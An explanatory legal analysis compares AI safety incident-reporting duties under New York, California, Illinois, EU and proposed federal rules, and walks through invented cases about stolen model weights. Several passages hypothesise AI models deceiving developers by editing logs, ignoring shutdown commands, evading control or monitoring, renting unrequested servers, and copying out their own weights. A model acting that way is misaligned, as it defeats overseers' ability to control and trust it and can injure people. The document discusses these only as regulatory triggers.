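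Developers must also report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, and the model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion. If a model's cyberattack costs a retailer $80 million in repairs and lowers its market value by $2 billion, only the $80 million counts.

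Lawyers could disagree about how much harm this part of the definition requires. Suppose an unsupervised model attacks a power grid and 12 people die before engineers restore supply, though hundreds could have died. On a narrow reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties has not materialized until there are more than 50 casualties. On a broad reading, it is enough that the dangerous event happened and caused harm. The narrow reading fits the words better, but filing takes so little effort that a developer would be foolish to rely on that reading. Under the narrow reading, the authorities would also usually know about the disaster before the notice arrived, so the notice's main use would be to tell them that a model was involved.

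The Act also covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but doesn't define loss of control. The phrase could mean that the developer can't shut the model down, or only that the model acted against instructions. Under the looser meaning, it would be a critical safety incident if a warehouse robot run by a frontier model ignored a stop command and broke a worker's wrist.

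Finally, an incident occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that edits its own activity log to hide forbidden actions from its developer could qualify, but one that falsely tells a customer it has finished a task could not, because it has not subverted the developer's controls. The risk condition is the hardest to apply, since the Act provides no measure of a material increase. The developer, which has an interest in the outcome, makes the first judgment.

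### What the 2026 amendment removed

The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 would have required notice of far more events. According to National Law Review, it covered any known case of "critical harm" and four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Legislature lists the four: a model acting autonomously without a user's request; the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of model weights, or unauthorized access to them; a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; and unauthorized use of a model. It defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

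| Event | June 2025 version | Version that applies from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
| A safeguard against bioweapons questions fails for two days | Reportable if it shows an increased risk | Not reportable unless qualifying harm follows |
| A model rents outside servers that nobody asked for | Reportable if it shows an increased risk | Reportable only if somebody is hurt or the model deceives its developer in the required way |
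| An unsupervised model's cyberattack kills 60 people | Below the level of critical harm, but probably reportable as evidence of increased risk | Reportable |

The amendment limited the test of increased risk to deceptive models, where the wording is now "materially increased catastrophic risk". Theft of weights and failures of controls no longer count as incidents by themselves, and the definition no longer includes unauthorized use.

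The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The earlier figures come from a law firm's summary (Willkie, 2025), and the current ones from the New York State Legislature's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026).

Other changes made the duties stricter. The current duty covers every frontier developer, whereas the 2025 one covered only large developers, which the earlier print defines by their spending on computing. The amendment also lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to more than 50, and added the 24-hour warning and the summaries of risk from internal use.

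There was a decent case for narrowing the 2025 definition, but the legislature could have kept theft and major control failures on the list and dropped the rest. AI agents routinely take steps that no user specifically requested, and "unauthorized use" could include someone borrowing a family member's password. The requirement of demonstrable evidence would have excluded most such events, but cautious companies might have reported them anyway. The amended Act's opening findings call for authorities to be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a definition that mostly covers events only after someone is injured is badly suited to that purpose.

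### Illinois's start date and second recipient

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers begin on January 1, 2028. Incident reporting starts on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a text from May, sets the 2028 date for the framework and the audit and gives no separate date for incident notices. Carahsoft, a government technology vendor, also lists the 2027 date for incident reporting.

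In Illinois, a frontier developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that one occurred, as Morrison Foerster confirms. The Illinois text does not mention a determination, so the developer cannot argue that it may wait for its incident committee to make one. The notice goes to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The bill's sponsor describes the same recipients and deadlines, including 24 hours for the most urgent cases, in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

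The May text is clearer than New York's about modified models. If an unrelated company modifies a frontier model, the company that originally trained it is not the frontier developer of the modified version. The company that modified it is, if it meets the definition itself. The original developer therefore does not have to file the notice when an incident involves a copy of its public-weight model that another company fine-tuned. The company that fine-tuned it may not have to file one either, if it is too small to meet the definition.

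### The EU's deadlines by type of harm

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so a developer can be required to report incidents in the EU but not in New York. Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

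The EU defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is much wider than the American definition. If a chatbot's replies contribute to one user's suicide, the EU definition probably covers the death, but New York's probably doesn't, because one death is far short of a catastrophe and nobody lost control of the model in the ordinary sense.

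"Without undue delay" isn't a number, so the EU's voluntary Code of Practice supplies some. The days run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
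| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

Developers must report a failed power station sooner than a death. A plausible reason is that infrastructure failures can spread while officials wait, and it can take days to establish that a model contributed to a person's death.

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the provider's response. While the incident is unresolved, the provider updates its report at least every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, includes a root cause analysis. The American states make later reports optional, so a developer there could meet its duty by filing a single paragraph early on and never correcting it.

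Signing the code gives a provider an accepted way to show that it complies with Article 55. Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still report without undue delay, but has to justify its own interpretation of "undue delay". The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. The Act bars officials from disclosing trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports.

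### The four regimes compared

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 | In force |
| Trigger | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement (Code) |
| Threshold | Injury from weights access or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same | Death or serious harm, infrastructure disruption, or rights breach; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
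| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days (Code) |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate |
| Content | Date, reasons, short description, any internal use | Same | Same | Dates, harm, events, model and response; root cause later |
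| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Protected by the Act's secrecy rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

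The 24-hour warnings go to the police or another suitable authority, not necessarily to the agency in the table.

Suppose Birch, the invented large developer, supplies a model that runs machinery at a factory in Rotterdam. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the model overrides a shutdown command and kills a worker. Birch's engineers have convincing logs of this by 9 a.m. New York time. If the machinery is still dangerous, Birch must warn an appropriate authority, most obviously the Dutch emergency services, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Notices to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The EU report is due by March 11, and the California report by March 16.

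New York's law depends on the model's connection to the state, not on where the injury happens, so Birch must report the death in the Netherlands to New York as well as to the EU. The New York deadline comes a week earlier. Birch would be sensible to write one factual account by Thursday and send it to every authority it has to notify, then add the extra details the EU requires when it has them.

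### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the states a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their models internally, normally every three months, even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, a developer might test whether a coding agent that its researchers use could disable the company's monitoring, then summarize the results for the agency.

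These quarterly summaries matter because the state laws otherwise require little disclosure about unreleased models. A developer publishes a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. If Birch's staff use a powerful model for eight months before its release, no transparency report is due during that time, and the quarterly summary may be the only document from which a regulator can learn what the model could do.

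The duty is to send a summary of any assessment, so a developer that did no assessment in a given quarter could argue that it has nothing to send. Its own framework may commit it to regular assessments, but if that means only one a year, the state may receive only one meaningful summary a year.

Developers can also follow a different schedule if the office agrees in New York, or if the agency agrees under the May text of Illinois's bill. In California, a large developer only has to notify the emergency office in writing to set another "reasonable schedule." The May text puts the Illinois duty in the same section as the framework but doesn't attach the 2028 date to it, so large developers should prepare to send their first summaries to Illinois in 2027.

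New York's confidentiality clause for the summaries appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from the state's public-records law, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The wording was probably adapted from California's law, which puts the duty in its transparency section. A journalist could argue that New York's exemption therefore doesn't cover the summaries. The office would have a strong reply, because the Act separately requires it to limit access to them and records laws usually protect trade secrets. The legislature could fix the error by changing the section number.

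### Meeting New York's duty through a federal rule

New York allows a developer to satisfy the incident duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the office has designated by regulation. The office can designate a document if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, and if it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The developer must declare that it intends to rely on the document, and New York then treats the developer as having met the duty for as long as it complies.

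A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard must still send New York a copy of each federal incident report when it files the original, and breaking the federal standard counts as breaking New York's Act. The main benefit is that the developer can use one form and one deadline. California has a similar option but doesn't require the copies. Under the May text of Illinois's bill, a federal standard would qualify only if it also required independent audits, but a developer that met it could satisfy the whole Illinois Act.

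No obvious candidate exists yet. CIRCIA has the same deadline, but Congress wrote it for attacks on critical infrastructure, not catastrophic risk from AI models. A standard with a seven-day deadline would be stricter than California's and much looser than New York's, so the two states could reach opposite conclusions about it. New York's acceptance of guidance documents may matter because a federal agency can issue guidance without waiting for Congress.

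### The federal position

No federal statute specifically requires AI developers to report safety incidents. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents and ordered a reporting process. That is faster than any deadline in the state laws, but the executive branch can't create a civil penalty just by demanding disclosure. Unless New York formally designates the new process as equivalent, a federal report doesn't replace the one due to the state.

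Two bills in Congress would create binding duties. One is Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), drafted in June. The other, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would also create federal audits.

| | Moran bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models that the Commerce Secretary designates | All frontier developers |
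| Trigger | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; police for imminent danger |
| Later reports | Required as material information emerges | Developer may amend |
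| Maximum penalty | $2 million; each day counts separately | $1 million; each day counts separately |

The FRONTIER Act keeps the states' four kinds of incident but drops the injury requirement for two of them, so unauthorized access to weights or loss of control of a model would be reportable even if no one was injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds would then require no harm. Its author, who is not a lawyer, reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so this reading is possible, but a court could also decide that a model that staff stopped within a minute was never out of control. Commerce should define the phrase before the first deadline, or developers will report very different things.

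Moran's bill goes further than the state laws by making capabilities reportable. A developer would have to notify Commerce if a designated model could materially speed up the creation of weapons of mass destruction or enable serious attacks on important software. It would also have to report evidence that a model can, unprompted, substantially automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious national security or safety implications. Under the state laws, a developer that discovers such a capability in testing has no incident to report, because their definitions of an incident cover only events. The bill also covers attempts to evade human oversight, credible attempts to steal weights, and dangerous events that were avoided only by luck.

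This breadth would make the bill's seven-day deadline more useful than California's 15 days, and perhaps more useful than New York's 72 hours, because even a short deadline has no effect on events that fall outside a law's definition. But capabilities emerge gradually over weeks of testing, and a developer acting in good faith might struggle to say on which day it first believed that a model had reached the threshold.

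Moran's bill, like the FRONTIER Act, lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January. If the FRONTIER Act passed with its preemption clause, New York would probably lose its 72-hour rule but gain access to more information, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports. The attorneys general could also sue for penalties.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

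A $1 million fine is tiny relative to a leading developer's revenue. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. At that rate, $1 million was about 26 minutes' revenue. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that annualized revenue was close to $70 billion. If that's right, $1 million is less than eight minutes' revenue.

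The EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million on annualized revenue of $20 billion, or 600 times New York's penalty for a first violation. This comparison is rough because the EU uses turnover for the previous financial year, which is lower than annualized revenue for a fast-growing company. Even with half the turnover, the maximum would be $300 million.

Suppose a developer expects to lose $20 million in contracts if news of an incident report leaks, and sees a 10% chance that regulators would discover a failure to report. The expected fine for not reporting is at most $100,000 in New York but could reach $60 million in the EU. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but even if New York always did so, its fine could not change this developer's decision.

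Another weakness of the state penalties is that they don't clearly grow with delay. A developer that is one day late has already failed to report as required, and staying silent for another six months may add nothing to the fine. The two federal bills penalize each day separately, which gives a company that has missed its deadline a reason to file promptly. Thirty days' silence could cost up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and up to $60 million under Moran's bill.

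Other pressures to report incidents probably matter more than fines. Members of the public can report incidents to the state agencies, and employees who deal with catastrophic risk have whistleblower protection in California and Illinois. A developer that hides an incident may also lie about its safety practices, which is a separate violation. Confidentiality also makes honesty less risky, because a developer that reports a deceptive model to New York doesn't have to tell its customers or competitors.

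An incident report could give the attorney general evidence against the developer that filed it. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developer for breaking its framework. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the notice directly and is also the only official who can seek penalties, according to Carahsoft. The developer's lawyers will therefore want the notice to contain as little as possible, and the state forms allow it to be very short.

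Moran's bill would bar courts and agencies from using a report against the developer that filed it. The government could still use the information to stop a danger or enforce the reporting duty, and could punish the underlying conduct with evidence obtained elsewhere. This seems a good trade for near misses and early warnings, which officials may never hear about otherwise. It is harder to defend after a death, when the report might contain the clearest account of what the company knew.

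A more basic problem is that the reasonable-belief trigger depends on what the developer has learned. A company that reads its agents' logs every day will find and report more incidents than one that never looks. The state laws partly address this by requiring large developers to publish and follow procedures for identifying incidents, but smaller frontier developers have no such duty. An auditor or investigator should therefore ask how a company searches for incidents before treating a lack of reports as reassuring.

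### What the agencies can do with a report

California's developer portal takes incident reports and internal-use summaries. New York opened its own portal in November 2026, shortly before its reporting duty begins. The May text of Illinois's bill requires the emergency agency to create a reporting mechanism in consultation with the attorney general but sets no deadline. A developer that still can't find an Illinois form in January should send a written notice to both recipients and keep proof of delivery, since the 72-hour deadline applies whether or not a form is available.

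The agencies must review developers' reports, but the state laws don't require them to reply, investigate or warn other developers. The incident provisions also don't let the agencies order a developer to switch a model off. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary that power in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order could restrict a model for up to 45 days and a final order for up to 90, with the possibility of renewal. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

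States will probably receive few reports, because most kinds of reportable incident require an injury or a catastrophe. A bigger concern is whether agencies have the expertise to assess them. For a report about a deceptive model, someone at the agency has to understand the developer's monitoring, judge whether a test provoked the behavior, and decide whether the behavior shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. A cybersecurity specialist could follow part of this, but would need help from people who evaluate frontier models. New York can charge large developers for the cost of its program, which should make it easier to hire such evaluators. SB 53 contains no equivalent charge.

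Starting January 1, 2027, California must publish anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's annual reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If California's first report covers only one or two incidents, the emergency office will have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying the companies. A count of zero would be even harder to interpret, because it could mean that no qualifying incident occurred, that developers missed some, or that they chose not to report them.

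## Deciding whether stolen model weights must be reported

None of the three state laws, including New York's, requires a developer to report the theft of its model weights unless the theft leads to a death or injury. Signatories of the EU's code must report the theft within five days whether or not anyone is hurt, and a listed company may also have to disclose it to investors in a public SEC filing.

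### Why weight theft fits financial thresholds badly

Most reporting thresholds in finance depend on an interruption or on harm to customers. An intruder who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the service keeps running, and the intruder need not touch any customer records. The bank regulators' 36-hour rule would probably not cover such a theft, however valuable the weights, because it applies only to actual or likely disruptions.

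The harm may also come months later, through someone who had no part in the break-in. A developer can't disable a stolen copy of its model the way a bank can cancel stolen cards. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls safeguards on openly published weights "effectively meaningless", because anyone running the model can bypass them. Anyone running stolen weights can bypass the safeguards in the same way.

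Two of the financial rules, DORA and CIRCIA, fit the theft of model weights better. Under DORA, once an incident affects a critical service, malicious access that may lead to data loss is enough to make it reportable. CIRCIA's minimum threshold for reporting includes a substantial loss of confidentiality. Both tests depend on what the intruder accessed, so a theft can meet them on the first day.

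### Five questions to answer

Fir is an invented frontier developer listed on Nasdaq. On a Monday, its security team finds that someone used an engineer's stolen login to access the storage system that holds an unreleased 2-trillion-parameter model. Fir needs to answer five questions and should start on all of them at once, because some take hours and others take months. The times below are rough estimates for a company with good logs.

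| Question | Evidence that settles it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder access? | Login records, storage logs, the cloud provider's own logs | Hours to 2 days |
| Did they copy it? | Records of files read, volume of outbound traffic | 1 day to 2 weeks |
| Is the copy complete and usable? | List of files taken, encryption-key logs, a trial run with the same files | 1 to 5 more days |
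| Who may hold it? | The attackers' tools and servers, offers for sale, help from intelligence agencies | Weeks, or never |
| What can the model do? | Capability tests with the safeguards switched off | Hours if the tests exist, weeks if not |

A developer can sometimes answer the second question by comparing the model's size with the amount of data that left its network. At one byte per parameter, Fir's model takes up 2 terabytes. Suppose the logs show that only 300 gigabytes left the network while the intruder had access. The intruder could have compressed the weights first, but 300 gigabytes would leave just 1.2 bits per parameter, which would probably ruin the model. Fir can then reasonably conclude that nobody took a complete copy.

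That conclusion depends on the logs covering every route out and the whole period of access. A thief who sent 20 gigabytes a day would have the full model in 100 days without causing an obvious spike in traffic. If two days of logs are missing, Fir can't rule out copying, and it should write that in its incident record instead of "no evidence of exfiltration".

Fir's engineers can test whether a copy is usable by trying to run the model from only the files that the intruder read. Encrypted files are useless to a thief who didn't also get the keys. The thief also needs suitable software and hardware, but a foreign state can obtain both, so the copy may be usable even if Fir's own serving code is safe.

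Fir may never learn who holds the copy. It shouldn't delay a notice to find out, because none of the rules makes the duty to report depend on the thief's identity. The model's capabilities should be easier to establish, but Fir needs results from tests run without safeguards, since the thief can remove the safeguards. This is harder for an unreleased model, which Fir may not have finished testing.

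### Three cases under each rule

In the first case, the intruder opened the folder containing Fir's weights, and the logs neither prove nor rule out copying. In the second, a foreign state took a complete copy of the unreleased model, and nobody has been hurt. In the third, criminals obtained the stolen copy and used it nine months later to attack a hospital's computers, injuring several patients.

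| Rule | Access, no proof of copying | Complete copy, no injury | Later attack injures people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (from January 1, 2027) | No | No | Yes, 72 hours |
| Illinois (from January 1, 2027) | No | No | Yes, 72 hours |
| California (in force) | No | No | Yes, 15 days |
| EU code (signatories) | Unclear; depends on whether the breach is "serious" | Yes, 5 days | Yes, 15 days for serious injury or 10 for a death, as well as the theft report |
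| SEC Item 1.05 (listed companies) | Only if material | Probably, 4 business days | Very probably, as an amendment or a new filing |
| CIRCIA (no final rule yet) | Possibly | Probably, 72 hours, if the rule covers Fir | Update to the theft report |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, 72 hours | Yes, 72 hours | Yes, 72 hours |
| Moran bill (proposed) | Yes if it was a credible attempt at theft, 7 days | Yes, 7 days | Yes, 7 days or sooner |

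The table omits New York's Part 500, the bank regulators' rule and DORA because Fir is not a financial firm. If Fir supplies a bank, its contract may still require it to tell the bank.

### The injury condition in the state laws

The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois General Assembly's final text, Public Act 104-0538, both set the condition that the theft "results in death or bodily injury".

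California's statute, available as ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also includes this condition. Amendments to the bill added it, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), includes the injury condition, but Crowell & Moring's summary, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, lists unauthorized access to weights without it. A compliance officer relying on the second summary would wrongly conclude that Illinois requires a report in the first two cases.

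The condition also weakens the 24-hour warning requirement. New York and Illinois require the warning when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident. If Fir learned that the thief planned to attack a hospital the next day, neither law, read literally, would require Fir to warn anyone, though it should call the police and the hospital at once.

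In the third case, Fir has to decide whether the theft "resulted in" injuries that a criminal caused months later. Under the 2025 print of New York's bill, harm by an "intervening human actor" counted against a developer only if the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The current Act has no such rule for stolen weights. The sensible course is to report if the stolen model contributed materially to the attack, because the clause would cover almost nothing if it required the thief to injure someone personally.

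The deadlines also don't start until Fir learns that the attackers used its model. Suppose the FBI seizes a server and, at 10 a.m. on October 4, 2027, sends Fir digital fingerprints of the files on it, which match Fir's weights. Fir now has a reasonable belief that the attackers used its model, so it must notify New York and Illinois by 10 a.m. on October 7 and California by October 19. If Fir had signed the EU code and discovered the theft in January, the EU's AI Office would have known about the stolen copy for about nine months.

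In New York, a theft that injures no one might still be reportable as a loss of property. A catastrophic risk can consist of more than $1 billion in lost property, and the Act defines property to include intangible property. If a model evades Fir's control and copies its own weights to an outside server, Fir could be said to have lost an intangible asset worth more than that. This argument is ambitious because Fir still has the original, and it wouldn't cover theft by a person, since the Act requires the model itself to do something on its list. But a model that copied itself out would often have deceived Fir's monitoring too, and Fir might have to report that deception anyway.

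### Exfiltration under the EU code

The EU code treats the loss of the weights as harm in itself, whether an outsider steals them or the model copies itself out. Voluntary federal guidance published in October 2026 separates these two events. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the AI system is the source of a "control incident", while a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. A model copying itself out could therefore count as both kinds of incident.

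Fir could argue that the EU duty doesn't cover its unreleased model, because the AI Act regulates models that a provider places on the EU market. However, the code asks signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, so a signatory would have a weak case for not reporting the theft of its most advanced model.

A company that hasn't signed has a better argument for not reporting the theft, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention stolen weights. But the definition does cover serious harm to property. The AI Office might reply that losing exclusive control of a model worth billions is such harm, and neither side could be confident of winning.

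### Whether investors would need to know

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K applies to theft of weights even if every system stays online, because the SEC defines a cybersecurity incident to include an unauthorized event that jeopardizes the confidentiality of a company's information. The definition also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so it would include a theft of Fir's weights from its cloud provider. Fir would still have to decide whether a reasonable investor would consider the theft material.

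When a copy of its model is stolen, Fir loses exclusivity. It still has the model and can still sell it, so what it spent on training is a poor measure of the loss. Suppose Fir has annual revenue of $60 billion and expects the new model to add $12 billion in its first year, mostly because rivals will need eight months to match it. Fir thinks it would lose $4 billion of that if the copy reached a competitor, and it puts the chance of this at 25%. The expected loss is therefore $1 billion, or 1.7% of revenue.

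The SEC's staff have long warned companies not to rely on a percentage alone to judge materiality, though Fir's finance staff might call this immaterial because accountants often use 5% as a rule of thumb. Under the Supreme Court's test, the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, and most investors would not ignore a 25% chance of the company losing its lead over its rivals. When the SEC adopted Item 1.05, it also named harm to competitiveness and reputation as possible material impacts.

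Much of a developer's value can depend on its future models, as Anthropic's figures show. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and its offer price valued the shares outstanding at about $1.1 trillion. That is about 16 times annualized revenue. Investors at that price are mostly paying for future growth, and they would want to know if a rival might soon have the model expected to produce that growth.

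The risk of lawsuits adds to the case for disclosure. Shareholders could sue if Fir had exaggerated its security, and so could people harmed by the stolen model. Fir's existing disclosures might also become misleading, for example if they warn investors that attackers "could" steal its weights when Fir knows that they already have. State penalties matter less, because a New York fine of $1 million for breaking a promise about weight security would be trivial to Fir.

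The second case is therefore probably material. The first is less clear and depends on how likely it is that the weights were copied. Fir must decide without unreasonable delay, even if some facts are still uncertain. If the traffic records will arrive on Thursday, Fir can reasonably wait for them, but it can't reasonably wait three months to learn which country was responsible.

Fir should also stop staff who know about the possible theft from trading its shares while it investigates. At Anthropic, for example, non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. An engineer who sold shares after reading the storage logs could face an insider-trading case, even if the company later decided it had nothing to disclose.

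The Attorney General might allow a delayed filing if a foreign state stole the weights, because publicity could reveal to the thieves that investigators are watching them. Fir should contact the FBI before it decides whether the theft is material, since four business days is very little time to obtain a written finding.

Materiality is a poor measure of public danger, though. Suppose thieves take a retired model that earns Fir nothing but can still give expert help with a biological weapon. Investors might reasonably consider the theft immaterial. By contrast, the theft of a harmless but very profitable video model could require a public filing within days.

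### Which developers are listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, went public in June, and Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were already listed. All of these companies now have to comply with Item 1.05.

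OpenAI does not appear to have listed its shares or publicly filed to do so by early December 2026. It could have filed a confidential draft, which the SEC lets companies submit before announcing anything. A company preparing to list has no Form 8-K duty yet, but it would have to disclose a material theft in its prospectus. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Item 1.05 doesn't apply to them.

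### Known thefts and attempts

No leading American developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a complete, unreleased frontier model. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a developer could lawfully have not reported it to state governments, and a private company had no duty to tell investors.

The best-known leak of weights involved Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them publicly online. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies still spread. The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer posted a compressed version of an older model online. Neither leak would have been reportable under today's state laws, because nobody was known to have been hurt. LLaMA was also trained with less than a hundredth of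 the computing power a model must exceed for those laws to apply.

Thieves have also taken secrets about how to build models. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI messaging forum and stole details of the company's designs, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, reportedly because no customer or partner information had been stolen and it believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. The press revealed the break-in in July 2024. Whether customer data was stolen is a poor test of how serious a theft from an AI developer is, although it would make sense for a bank.

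Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. He had authorized access to much of what he took, so a developer that looks only for break-ins could miss a similar theft.

Weights can also leak from companies that host models for others. Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) reports that in the first, intruders reached partially created models in some cases. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that in the second, intruders got into development machines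 through an outside cloud provider. Fireworks notified the affected customers. The state laws put the reporting duty on the frontier developer, so a developer that stores weights with a host needs a contract requiring the host to report a breach within hours.

*AI #192* by thezvi describes how red teamers (friendly testers who break into systems to find weaknesses) got into Anthropic's Slack workspace through flaws at third parties. A spy could learn from a company's chat messages where its weights are and who has access to them, even though the messages don't contain the weights themselves. The Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (December 4, 2026) reports that reviews found the two companies lacked sufficient protection against sophisticated attacks aimed at stealing weights. After a theft, a developer that had received such a review would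 struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can imitate a model without access to its weights by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Unlike a copy made from stolen weights, a distilled model has different weights and usually lacks some of the original's abilities.

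Security flaws can make distillation cheaper. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) describes Xint's claim that a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations, let researchers move reasoning traces between models. These traces record a model's intermediate steps, so a rival model can learn more from them than from final answers.

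The state clause on weights doesn't cover distillation, because distillation is not unauthorized access to weights. The EU code's reference to exfiltration probably doesn't cover it either. To detect distillation, investigators look for groups of accounts with similar questions and payment details, and they may find nothing unusual in the storage logs. A listed developer should still consider whether a large distillation campaign has damaged its competitive position enough to matter to investors.

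The 2025 print of New York's RAISE Act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a guide from January, predicted that this provision would survive, but the current definition omits it. A distilled model now counts only if its training exceeds the computing threshold, and an imitator may stay below that threshold because distillation takes little compute.

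### Whether every unauthorized copy should be reportable

A simpler rule would require developers to report any confirmed unauthorized copy of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The main argument for it is that early notice would let an agency warn other developers about the same attackers, help hospitals and utilities prepare for what the model can do, and look for computing clusters running it. Under the current state laws, the notice arrives after the injury, when most of that help is too late.

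Such a rule would also be easy to apply, because Fir would only have to establish that a copy exists, not predict what someone will do with it. The rule should produce far fewer notices than the large number expected under CIRCIA, since few companies train frontier models and they have strong reasons to restrict where the weights go.

Without exceptions, the rule would cover some trivial events, such as an engineer copying a model to an unapproved office machine and the security team deleting it a few days later. Legislators could exclude copies that never left the developer's control and weights the developer had already published.

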